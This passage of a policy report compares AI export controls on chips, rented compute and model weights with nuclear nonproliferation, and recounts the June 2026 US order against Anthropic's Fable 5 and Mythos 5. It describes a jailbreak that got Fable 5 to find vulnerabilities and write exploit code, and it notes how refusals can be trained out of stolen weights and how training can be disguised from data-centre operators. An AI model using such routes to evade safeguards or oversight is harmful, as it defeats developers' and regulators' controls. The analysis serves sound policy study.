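| Metering inside the chip | A trustworthy count of operations | Needs research and development |
| Offline licences and communication caps | Limits on use after sale | Proposals |

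H100s already contain counters that track operations, but Nvidia built them to find faults, and an owner who controls the chip's internal software could interfere with them. One proposed design would scatter 10,000 small security circuits across the chip, each checking that the owner still has permission to use it. The circuits would take up less than 1% of an H100, but they would be hard to secure against a government that has the chip in its own laboratory and plenty of time. Ansari suggests a more modest standard, also used by nuclear inspectors, under which tampering can be possible as long as it leaves evidence.

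Even so, Ansari cites an estimate that secure metering would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. Millions of chips without it are already in use, though if the total kept doubling every nine months, they would make up only about a sixteenth of it in three years. But by then China may be making many more of its own chips, and Huawei would have no reason to add American meters to them.

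### A hospital's model and a dangerous one

Chips fail the clear-line test because a chip that trains a hospital's model to read scans performs the same kinds of multiplication as one that trains a model to design pathogens. A single general-purpose model may even contain enough biological knowledge to help both doctors and poisoners. A chip also keeps no lasting trace of its past work, whereas dust in an enrichment plant can reveal what the operator has done.

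Governments can still set controls by the quantity of computing used. Training a model that only reads scans might take a few dozen chips, and Sastry and colleagues recommend not regulating computing on such a small scale. EU law presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk. But Ansari notes that regulators depend on developers' own figures for this, and that no independent technical method exists to verify them. Quantity is also an imperfect guide to danger. Sastry and colleagues warn that a specialised model could have dangerous abilities without much compute, while many of the largest training runs produce ordinary commercial assistants.

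Separating those cases requires knowing how the owner uses the chips. According to Ansari, software can identify AI training from a cluster's power consumption and network traffic with 95% accuracy, at least when the operator isn't trying to disguise it, but it can't determine the model's purpose. That would require examining the training data or testing the finished model, and a government with a secret weapons project would be very unlikely to let foreign inspectors do either.

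## Computing power rented from data centres abroad

A company that cannot legally buy an AI chip may still be able to rent one in another country. Until November 2026, US export rules mostly did not cover such rentals, so a Chinese developer could train a model in Malaysia on Nvidia chips that it could not have imported. The United States now requires licences for the larger rentals. Whether this works will depend a good deal on how well data-centre operators can identify their customers and those customers' owners.

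### Why a rule about shipping chips misses the renter

Renting chips is ordinary cloud computing. A developer might rent 2,000 chips in a Malaysian data centre for three months. Its engineers log in from Beijing, upload their data and code, start the training run and download the weights when it ends. Only data crosses the border, so customs officers have nothing to inspect, and a location check would show the chips where they should be.

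American export law mainly regulates shipments. In January 2009 BIS issued an opinion that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to its rules, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, from the law firm Wiley. However, a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China needs a licence for advanced chips even outside China, a requirement that BIS repeated in guidance this year, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg report. Without a licence, such a company could not install these chips in its own data centre in Malaysia, but it could be the largest or only tenant of a data centre there that someone else owned.

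Malaysia had little reason to object to the rentals. In June 2025 its trade ministry was looking into reports that Chinese users had got round US chip controls there. According to Fortune (2025), the ministry said that servers with Nvidia chips were not controlled goods under Malaysian law and that data centres were free to make their own commercial decisions. It added that circumventing export controls was illegal, but under BIS's interpretation at the time, renting computing power did not circumvent them.

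### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. It is an interim final rule, so it applies while the public is still commenting on it. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, according to the Bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). One outside expert said they had never seen such an arrangement before.

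The rule controls renting indirectly, through the chips. An exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre abroad if it has "knowledge" that the data centre will provide a significant volume of compute, directly or indirectly, to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. In US export law, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, so an exporter cannot avoid the rule by not asking who the customers are. If a data centre takes on such a customer later, its owner or operator needs a licence. BIS will decide applications case by case.

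The rule applies to exports and transfers within foreign countries, so it apparently does not cover chips that have never left the United States. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill in Congress, would address remote access more directly.

A "significant" volume is more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), at one data centre or across several linked ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the limit is about 758 H100s, or 95 servers drawing roughly a megawatt. Training the 100-billion-weight model described earlier would take that many chips about eleven months, and a run of 10²⁶ operations more than ten years. Renters who stay under the limit can therefore do small training runs but not leading ones.

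The limit restricts running models much less than training them. One eight-chip server has 640 gigabytes of memory, three times the size of that model's weights, so 95 servers could run at least 95 copies, each answering many users at once. A company could also rent 700 chips at each of twenty sites. If it connected the sites to train one model, they would probably count as linked, since the definition covers sites that share resources and balance their work as a unified whole. They might not count as linked if each site ran its own copies of a finished model.

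| What the Chinese company does | Before 19 November 2026 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Buys advanced chips for a data centre in China | Licence | Licence |
| Buys them for its own data centre in Malaysia | Licence | Licence |
| Rents more than 12 million TPP from another company's data centre in Malaysia | No licence | Licence |
| Rents less than that | No licence | No licence for the rental |
| Rents chips to run recommendations for an online shop or social network | No licence | No licence for the rental |

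Separately, exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, even if no Chinese customer is involved, because BIS sees a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" in those countries. The commerce secretary can add other countries. Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from this requirement if they report monthly (Stan 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). They must still comply with the part about Chinese customers. Countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or tighter chip controls.

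Operators that were already renting out this much compute to Chinese companies have 90 days, until about 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". That threat is serious for an operator that plans to buy the next generation of Nvidia chips, but weaker for one that already has all the chips it wants.

### Megaspeed and the problem of knowing the customer

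The Bureau of Industry and Security now requires data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories to check their customers thoroughly, including whether anyone in Macau or the embargoed countries owns or controls them, even through other companies. The case of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, suggests how hard that can be.

The Department of Commerce began investigating possible export violations involving Megaspeed in 2024, according to its joint statement with the Department of Justice (2026). In June 2025 Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and American and Singaporean officials made an on-site check and interviewed Megaspeed's chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. On 23 November 2026 the United States added Megaspeed to its trade blacklist, according to The Straits Times' *US blacklists S'pore-based chip firm Megaspeed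 linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). The joint statement announced no charges against the company, which says its business was lawful. Singapore's police had found no offence by mid-November, though investigations continue, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026).

Thairath reports that Megaspeed began as the Singapore subsidiary of 7Road, a Chinese gaming company. 7Road sold it to a company in the British Virgin Islands that Megaspeed's founder controlled. In November 2023 that company sold it to a Singaporean shell company, whose owner is now Megaspeed's chief executive. Customs data reportedly show that Megaspeed imported about 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion.

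Records traced Megaspeed's ownership to shell companies run from Shanghai, according to Tom's Hardware's account of a New York Times investigation, although Nvidia denied that Megaspeed had any ties to China. US inspectors who visited Megaspeed's Malaysian data centre in late 2024 reportedly found servers still sealed in their crates. Someone may have planned to ship them on, or the building may not have been ready. Another Tom's Hardware article reports Bloomberg's finding that Megaspeed had imported more hardware than its declared data-centre capacity seemed to explain. *MegaSpeed*, a short entry by Nanos, Nishball and Patel in a review of cloud companies, names Alibaba as the primary customer, but the reviewers could not get access to the service to test it.

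Even if all of this is accurate, whether anyone broke the law still depends on who owned Megaspeed and what it did with the chips. If it had a Chinese parent, its chip purchases needed licences. If it was independent and rented its chips to Alibaba in Malaysia, the rental was probably legal at the time, though BIS now makes claims about the legality of earlier rentals, which Morrison Foerster considers contestable. If it sent the chips on to China, it was smuggling them. A seller would have seen much the same order in all three cases, from a Singaporean company buying a great many servers for delivery to South-East Asia.

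Megaspeed has hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). A census could show whether any chips are missing, but not who had used the others or who really owns the company. The difficulty is tracing the people behind the contracts. The new rule's size limit would not have been an obstacle, because 136,000 chips are about 180 times the limit even if each is only as fast as an H100.

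### Renting compute and buying reactor fuel

Renting out compute resembles selling reactor fuel in that the supplier keeps the scarce equipment, sells what it produces, and can stop supplying it. Nuclear suppliers use fuel sales to soften their refusals to sell the equipment, since paragraph 12 of their guidelines commits them to helping buyers obtain fuel. The November rule contains no similar commitment. It restricts the service because the component is already restricted, and American and Malaysian cloud companies in Malaysia need the same licence to serve a large Chinese customer. The United States could still use those licences to offer Chinese companies computing time in place of chips, but it has not promised to.

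Withholding rented computing power puts pressure on a customer faster than withholding reactor fuel. A data centre operator can close an account and stop a training run within seconds. A power reactor usually runs for a year or more between refuellings, and its owner can keep spare fuel, so stopping deliveries may have no effect for a long time.

However, the customer keeps whatever it has already trained. Training programs regularly save a copy of the weights in case a machine fails. If the operator cuts off access, a customer that has downloaded these copies loses only the work done since the last one, and can continue training with another operator or on its own chips. Finished weights are just as easy to download. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, is a 2-terabyte file that takes about 27 minutes to send over a 10-gigabit connection. The operator cannot usefully demand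 the file back, because it has no way of knowing how many copies exist.

A fuel supplier is in a much better position. Fuel for most power reactors arrives in numbered assemblies, each weighing several hundred kilograms, and inspectors can count them before and after use. When Russia agreed in 2005 to fuel Iran's reactor at Bushehr, it required Iran to send the spent fuel back. Even if a buyer keeps its spent fuel, it can't get the plutonium out without a reprocessing plant. Someone with a set of weights needs only enough chips to run the model, far fewer than it took to train it.

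A training run on rented chips is more like the enrichment service that power companies buy. They often supply their own natural uranium, pay for the separative work and take away the enriched product, while the enricher keeps its centrifuges. This is reasonably safe because the enricher sets the enrichment level and can measure it, so it knows that it is handing over 4% material. An operator that rents out chips for training usually doesn't know what sort of model the customer takes away.

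The fuel comparison works better when the customer rents chips to run a finished model. After a cut-off, the customer still has the weights but can serve only as many users as its other chips allow. That could be a severe loss for a company whose product has millions of users.

For a time the United States also planned to control the export of trained models. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) controlled the weights of certain advanced closed-weight models. According to the Trade Compliance Resource Hub (2025), cloud providers were in some cases supposed to ask whether a customer intended to export the model it had trained, and apply for a licence if necessary. The government never enforced these controls, and the November rule formally removed the export category for weights. The bureau could presumably still attach conditions about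 weights to an individual rental licence.

There are also far more potential suppliers of rented computing power than there are enrichment companies. Four companies do nearly all the world's commercial enrichment, while anyone with enough money, electricity and chips can open a data centre. A customer that one operator turns away needs only to find another with spare capacity. Rented computing power therefore passes the few-holders test only because the chips do, and only while data centres abroad prefer American chips. If Huawei began exporting large numbers of its own chips, its customers could rent them to anyone.

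### What an operator can see of a customer's work

An operator knows who signed the contract, who pays, and how many chips the customer has and for how long. From the number of chips and the rental period, it can work out the most computing the customer could have done. A thousand H100s running for 30 days can complete about 10²⁴ useful operations, so a customer who rented them for that month could not have used them to train a model that needed 10²⁶.

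The operator can often tell training from other work too. During training, thousands of chips repeatedly compute together and then exchange results, so their power use and network traffic follow a regular rhythm for weeks. Chips that run a finished model are busier when its users are awake. Ansari reports detecting training with 95% accuracy from signs like these, but that figure applies only if nobody disguises them. A customer could hide the rhythm by giving the chips pointless work during the pauses between computations, which would slow the training or use more electricity.

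The operator of a data centre usually cannot see a customer's data, code or model weights. Large customers often rent whole machines and install their own software, so the operator may not have a login. Customers can also encrypt what they store, and recent Nvidia chips can shield data from the operator during computation. Hospitals and banks have good reasons to want this protection. The operator can measure how much data leaves the data centre, but a 2-terabyte encrypted file could be a model, a backup or a collection of video.

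The operator also cannot easily tell who a customer is acting for. A reseller might rent 5,000 chips and pass the logins to ten other companies. The operator can see where the connections come from, but users in China can route theirs through a server in Singapore. The November rule covers indirect access, so the operator would also need to check the reseller's customers, and the reseller has ordinary commercial reasons for not naming them.

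This makes the exemption for recommendation systems hard to enforce. BIS exempted them because it thinks they pose less of a threat to national security, which is reasonable, but the exemption depends on what the customer is computing. ByteDance, for example, runs video apps that depend on recommendations and also develops large language models. It could use the same rented chips for either, and the operator would largely have to rely on ByteDance to say which.

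## Closed model weights

The entire result of a training run is stored in one file of numbers, the model's weights. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models private and sell only the models' output, because a customer who had the weights could stop paying. A government that wanted to withhold the weights of leading models would therefore be asking these companies to do what they already do. It would have more trouble with thieves, and with rival developers who publish models nearly as good for anyone to download.

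### A training run on a portable drive

Weights are the most concentrated component in the supply chain. The weights from the run of 10²⁶ operations described earlier would fit on a drive that weighs less than a phone. Producing them would take 32,000 chips 90 days, in servers weighing over 500 tonnes. That is about 69 million chip-hours, which would cost some $140 million at an assumed $2 an hour, excluding salaries, data and failed experiments.

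Moving the file is quick. Suppose a model has a trillion weights (developers also call them parameters) and its developer stores each one in a single byte, half the size assumed earlier, so that the model runs more cheaply. The file is then one terabyte. Over a line that carries one gigabit a second, which many homes have, sending it takes

(10¹² bytes × 8 bits per byte) / (10⁹ bits per second) = 8,000 seconds

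or about 2.2 hours. Larger models take longer, but not enough to matter. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters according to the investor Tunguz. At one byte each, it would take a little over six hours.

Model weights are more like weapon-grade uranium than an enrichment plant, because the slow and expensive work is already done. Unlike uranium, though, weights can be stolen by copying them, which leaves the original in place. A thief who takes 27.8 kg of uranium, enough for about one bomb, leaves the owner with that much less.

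A model's weights do not reveal how its developer made it. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) looked at sixteen notable open-weight releases and found that none included the full data recipe. Someone who obtained the weights would therefore still need training know-how to build the model's successor.

### Few holders with a short lead

Epoch AI ranks models on an index that combines many benchmarks. In its May 2026 table, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta each had a closed model that scored above the best open-weight one, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6. Alibaba's best closed model scored below it. The four companies ahead are all American, so one government could license or refuse every transfer of their weights. By that count, closed weights pass the few-holders test more easily than enrichment does.

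Closed models have a short lead over open ones, though estimates vary. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, finds the date when a publicly sold closed model first reached an open model's score. Mozilla compares the length of tasks that models can complete. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, covers only cybersecurity, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a visual reasoning test based on photographs of furniture assembly. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 sets of test questions and separates the public sets from the private ones.

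| Estimate | What it measures | Lag of the best open model |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | 93 days |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks | About 4.4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public tests | 4–6 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Furniture assembly | About 7 months |
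| *How far behind are open models?* | Private tests | 8–10 months |

The larger figures are probably closer to the truth for someone worried about misuse. Developers can tune a model to do well on public tests, and if open developers do this more, those tests will flatter their models. Closed developers may also have stronger models that they haven't released, as Raschka points out. On the other hand, the lag shows little sign of growing, despite four years of chip controls. On Raschka's measure, Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. (The lag then grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better model, which is how it reached 93 by 3 December.)

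Even ten months is far short of the several years that the lead-time test requires. A state denied the weights of a leading model can wait for a Chinese company to publish an equivalent model, whereas Iran had to work for 19 years to get from centrifuge drawings to a working cascade. The state may not need a large data centre either. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards matched the leading models of a year or less earlier.

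A lead of months can still be useful in cybersecurity, where defenders can use the stronger model to find and repair flaws before attackers have its equal. A software company loses that benefit if it takes half a year to act. Open models are already useful to attackers, however. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu, could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users received the update.

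### No missing stock and no clear line

Closed model weights fail the inspectability test more completely than lithography machines, chips or rented computing. Nuclear inspectors look for missing material, but copying a model leaves the original in place, so the owner's records would show no loss. Inspectors could compute a digital fingerprint of the original file and search for it on other computers, but they would need access to the suspected state's computers, and even slight rounding of the weights would change the fingerprint while barely affecting the model. A large service running the model would need many chips, which are easier to find, but a small group of engineers using it in secret would not need many.

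Closed model weights also fail the clear-line test. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and a hosted service can add filters and close accounts. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without the filters and train it further to remove the refusals. The safeguards separate benign use from dangerous use only while the developer keeps the weights private.

Governments could set a threshold based on the amount of computing used in training, as they have done elsewhere, but this works poorly for weights. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, a closed model that Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, took 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train, though it labels the figure speculative. Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot published about six months later, took around 5.8 × 10²⁴ and scored slightly higher on Epoch AI's index. A threshold of 10²⁶ operations would have covered Grok 4 but not Kimi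 K2.5, which took about one-seventeenth of that amount.

### Five levels of security

A supplier can withhold only what nobody can steal from it. The research organisation RAND proposed five security levels for weights in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), and defined each by the kind of attacker it should stop:

| Level | Should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
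| 3 | Organised criminal groups and insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by the most capable states |
| 5 | Those states' highest-priority operations |

RAND judged that no developer could yet reach the fifth level, and that getting there would probably take help from national security agencies.

Developers have claimed much less. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said its security measures were intended to stop criminal groups and most other attackers. It did not claim protection against sophisticated insiders or states that target the company specifically. That is roughly RAND's third level, with less protection against insiders. Google DeepMind also drew on RAND's levels in its safety framework that year, but it recommended them for models with particular dangerous abilities rather than claiming to have met them.

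These limits matter because suppliers usually most want to exclude a state. A developer at the third level can refuse to sell its weights to a foreign government, but does not promise to prevent that government's intelligence service from stealing them. After Khan's theft from Urenco, Pakistan still needed about a decade of work, whereas a stolen model is ready to use.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

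The Biden administration made the first attempt to control weights by law in January 2025, a week before it left office. BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which covered both chips and weights. It created a new export category, 4E091, for the weights of any closed model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, by the American law firm Perkins Coie, this threshold was roughly double what the most advanced models of the time had used, so no existing model was affected.

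Sending such weights to any country required a licence, but companies headquartered in the United States or 18 allied countries could receive them without one if they stored them securely and kept them out of China, Russia and other countries under a US arms embargo. BIS would presume denial for everyone else. The rule therefore treated India, Poland and Brazil like China on weights, although it offered those three a quota of chips.

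The rule, whose text is in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), also covered weights trained abroad if the developer had used chips subject to US controls. A French company that trained a large enough model on Nvidia chips in France would have needed American permission to send the model's weights to India.

Customers abroad could still use a controlled model over the internet, because the rule expressly let approved data centres offer hosted access.

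From January 2026, a facility storing controlled weights would have had to keep them on dedicated devices, vet its staff, and limit how fast data could leave. If the permitted rate was high enough for the weights to leave within six months, users could connect only through a narrow, well-defined interface, such as one for querying the model. For a one-terabyte model, that rate is about half a megabit per second. A service writing text for a few hundred people at once would exceed it, so any popular model would have needed the narrow interface.

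The rule did not control open-weight models. A developer could also train an open model further and keep the new version closed without triggering the controls, as long as the extra training stayed below 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or 25% of the total, whichever was higher. Another exemption covered closed models that were supposed to be weaker than the best open one. The security conditions were not to prevent "intentional publication" of weights. A developer that could not send its weights to a bank in Warsaw could therefore post them online for anyone to download, including people in China.

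BIS never enforced the rule. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced in a press release that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind and replace it. A year later, the department had neither rescinded nor replaced the rule. In the meantime, Senator Elizabeth Warren had asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, whether the press release counted as a rule that Congress could review.

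In *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), GAO found that the Commerce Department's decision not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule was final and changed what companies had to do, so the department had to submit it to Congress before it could take effect. The department had argued that its press release only began a longer process. GAO agreed about the rescission, because that was still just a plan. The rule would remain legally in force until the department completed a rescission.

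In the 18 months before November 2026, a company that exported controlled weights without a licence would have had only a press release to rely on. This stopped mattering for weights that November, when BIS removed the 4E091 category in its rule on remote access.

### What each open release takes away

The exemption for weaker closed models made sense in principle, because refusing to sell a model is pointless if buyers can download a better one for free. But as Perkins Coie describes it, the exemption covered closed models trained with fewer operations than the minimum needed to match the best open model, so it compared training operations rather than ability. Kimi K2.5 matched Grok 4 with about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations. Grok 4 had used far more, so the exemption, read literally, would have left it under control even though anyone could download an equally capable model.

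Suppose a government instead controlled only closed models that were more capable than the best open one. According to Raschka, the best open model on 3 December 2026 was Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. No closed model on public sale had reached that score before 1 September, so the government could have withheld only models released in the past three months.

The next strong open release would move that date forward again. The US government can't stop a developer in Beijing from releasing a model, so a Chinese start-up's releases would in effect determine which American models were still worth withholding.

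For example, on 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give foreigners access to two of its hosted models. The next day Zhipu released GLM 5.2 as an open model. R Street's *Model Panic* says that GLM 5.2 came within one percentage point of the leading American models at about a fifth of the cost. R Street opposes restrictions on open models, and its figure implies a smaller gap than most of the lags above. But a customer who had just lost access to an American model would not have needed a perfect substitute.

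### Whether to restrict open releases

According to Tech Policy Press, some US officials suggested export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models, in retaliation for alleged distillation of American models. Technology companies responded on 24 July with an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026). The letter compared open weights to open-source software, which supports most of the internet and which the US military uses.

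Some people accused Anthropic of wanting a ban to protect its business. Anthropic replied that it had never advocated one, and that open models without dangerous capabilities were "a public good". That reply leaves open who decides which capabilities are dangerous, and what happens to a model that has them. Mozilla reported in September that Washington had debated a ban and declined to impose one.

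Several measures are called bans on open models, but they would withhold different things. Forbidding American companies to use Chinese models would withhold nothing from anyone abroad. Stopping American developers from publishing their own weights would currently withhold very little. On Raschka's measure, the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the leading closed model, while Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. Keeping Ergo closed would therefore not have changed which model was the best available for download. Meyers (2026) asks in *Where the Weight Lies* whether a ban on open models could be implemented.

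Much of the case for restricting publication is that it can't be undone. A developer that discovers its hosted model helps people make weapons can change it or switch it off that afternoon, but it can do nothing about copies of published weights. The case against restriction is also partly about security. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* reports that supporters of open weights argue publication lets more people look for flaws. Brookings makes an economic argument, calling policies that impede open-weight development at home the greatest single potential threat to American leadership in AI. That seems too strong, given that the leading American models are closed.

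Some sources take positions in between. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) seeks to combine responsible openness with technical safeguards and preparation by society at large. Tech Policy Press argues that a ban would be a terrible idea but would hold open developers to the same duty to reduce risks as closed ones. That duty would have to apply before publication, because developers cannot fulfill it afterwards.

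Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, also starts from developers' loss of control once they publish a model, but argues that export controls can still work if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. Once a model is public, its file cannot be one of these chokepoints. A government could still restrict access to large numbers of chips, which a state needs to serve the model to many users or train it much further, and to the rented computing that can replace them. It could also act earlier, while a developer is still deciding whether to publish. None of this would stop a small group from running a published model on a few servers.

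### Licences to publish and the First Amendment

In the United States, a licence requirement for publishing weights might also be unconstitutional. The First Amendment protects speech, and courts are especially hostile to rules that require government permission to speak. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections either way.

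The closest precedent is about encryption. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged export rules that required a licence to publish encryption source code online. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled that the code was speech, because programmers use it to communicate ideas to each other, and that the licensing system was unconstitutional. The court then withdrew the decision to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing, so the question was never finally settled.

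Weights are a harder case for the publisher than source code, because a programmer can read code but nobody can learn what an author meant by reading a trillion numbers. The government could argue that weights are closer to a machine part than to a text. A developer could answer that researchers publish weights so that others can study them, and that the model's answers are text.

If courts treated weights as speech, the government might still be able to license their publication, but only under strict conditions. In film censorship cases, the Supreme Court has required that the censor decide quickly, that a judge review the decision promptly, and that the censor bear the burden of proof. In export licensing, by contrast, officials can normally take months to decide while the applicant waits, and courts have little role.

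The AI Diffusion Rule largely avoided this problem by not restricting publication. A company that sends closed weights to one foreign customer under a confidential contract has a much weaker claim to be speaking to the public. American law may therefore make such transfers the easiest to control, although they are also the ones companies were least likely to make.

### China's draft controls

China has less reason to worry about such objections, and its companies publish the strongest open models. All the open releases that *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists for February to August 2026 come from Zhipu and Moonshot. If Beijing stopped such releases, closed weights would become much easier to withhold from the rest of the world.

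In July, the Chinese commerce ministry called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss curbs on foreign access to their most advanced models, according to CNAS (2026). The options went as far as barring public release. On 16 October, the ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) describes top-ranked foundation models as one of the targets.

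The draft is milder than a ban on publication. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report, it would cover the deployment abroad of models that contain restricted technology, but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. Technology that is already public would stay unrestricted, and exports of open-source technology would get simplified licensing. The state-run Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that China would also ban outright the export of core technology from large models trained on key sensitive national data. Public consultation on the draft closed on 15 November.

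China has therefore arrived at much the same division as the AI Diffusion Rule, controlling the weights file but not sale of the service. However, the American rule exempted publication, while the Chinese draft appears to put at least some future open releases through a licensing process, even if a simplified one. The effect on open releases would depend largely on how often officials refused a license.

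CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, published in October, calls the draft a potential shift in Beijing's longtime support for open-weight models. It considers the implications for AI sovereignty, which broadly means a country's ability to run AI that no foreign supplier can switch off. A government with Kimi K3.1 Pro on its own servers already has that ability, and no later Chinese rule can remove the weights. But the model would become increasingly outdated, and without new releases the government would eventually have to choose between an old model it controls and a better one that someone else hosts.

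China could not cut off access to advanced open models by itself. If Chinese companies had published no weights since the summer, the best new open model in early December would probably have been Amazon's Ergo, which was about six months behind the leading closed model. The actual lag was about three months. To extend it to years, China and the United States would both have to stop their companies from publishing weights and prevent theft.

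## Access to a hosted model: the US order of June 2026

A developer that keeps its weights private can still let people use the model over the internet, and can stop them at any time. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department required a licence before any foreigner could use Anthropic's newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. The department withdrew the requirement 18 days after imposing it.

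### Eighteen days

Anthropic released the two models on 9 June. They share an underlying model but have different safeguards. Fable 5, the version for the general public, blocked much cybersecurity work. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners for defending computer systems.

On the evening of 11 June, Amazon told administration officials that its researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets round a model's safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called officials, who spent hours on Friday 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat.

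At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. Lutnick ordered the company not to give foreign nationals anywhere in the world access to either model without a licence, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), a Bloomberg report. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. Lutnick did not explain why the restriction was necessary. By about 10 p.m. Fable's users had lost access.

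Lutnick relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June he let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 without a licence to its own foreign employees and to organisations named in an annex, including their foreign employees. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he ended the licence requirement for both models, and Fable 5 went back on sale worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 returned only for a set of US organisations. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to offer it more widely, but was still working with the government on access for its other US and foreign partners.

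The June 30 letter was conditional. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) lists three commitments Anthropic had made: to look for and deal with security risks, to work with the government on standards for releasing models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick could bring back the licence requirement if the company broke these commitments or if circumstances changed. The law firm represented a customer suing over the order, so it is not a neutral source, but it quotes the letter directly.

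### The government's reasons and Anthropic's reply

Officials gave their reasons mostly in interviews and on social media. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, wrote that a trusted partner had found the jailbreak and that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model (Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026)). A senior official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us" (IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*). Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the government had based the decision on its own evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call (S&P Global (2026)). The government has not published that evaluation.

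Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reports what may have been a further reason for the order, a concern that someone in China had gained access to Mythos, although it was unclear who or how.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the jailbreak as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix any flaws in it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. In later tests, less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, identified the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

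Anthropic showed the Amazon report to Katie Moussouris, a security specialist, who told Axios that the researchers had asked questions defenders normally ask. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed a letter calling the threat overstated.

Anthropic ran these tests in its own defence, but anyone with Amazon's report and a copy of Kimi K2.7 could repeat the most important ones. The results are strong evidence that the output itself was harmless. However, the government may have been worried that if one trick got past Fable's safeguards, another might reach the much stronger hacking abilities that Fable shares with Mythos. An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. If that was the concern, it hardly matters that weaker models could match the output in Amazon's report.

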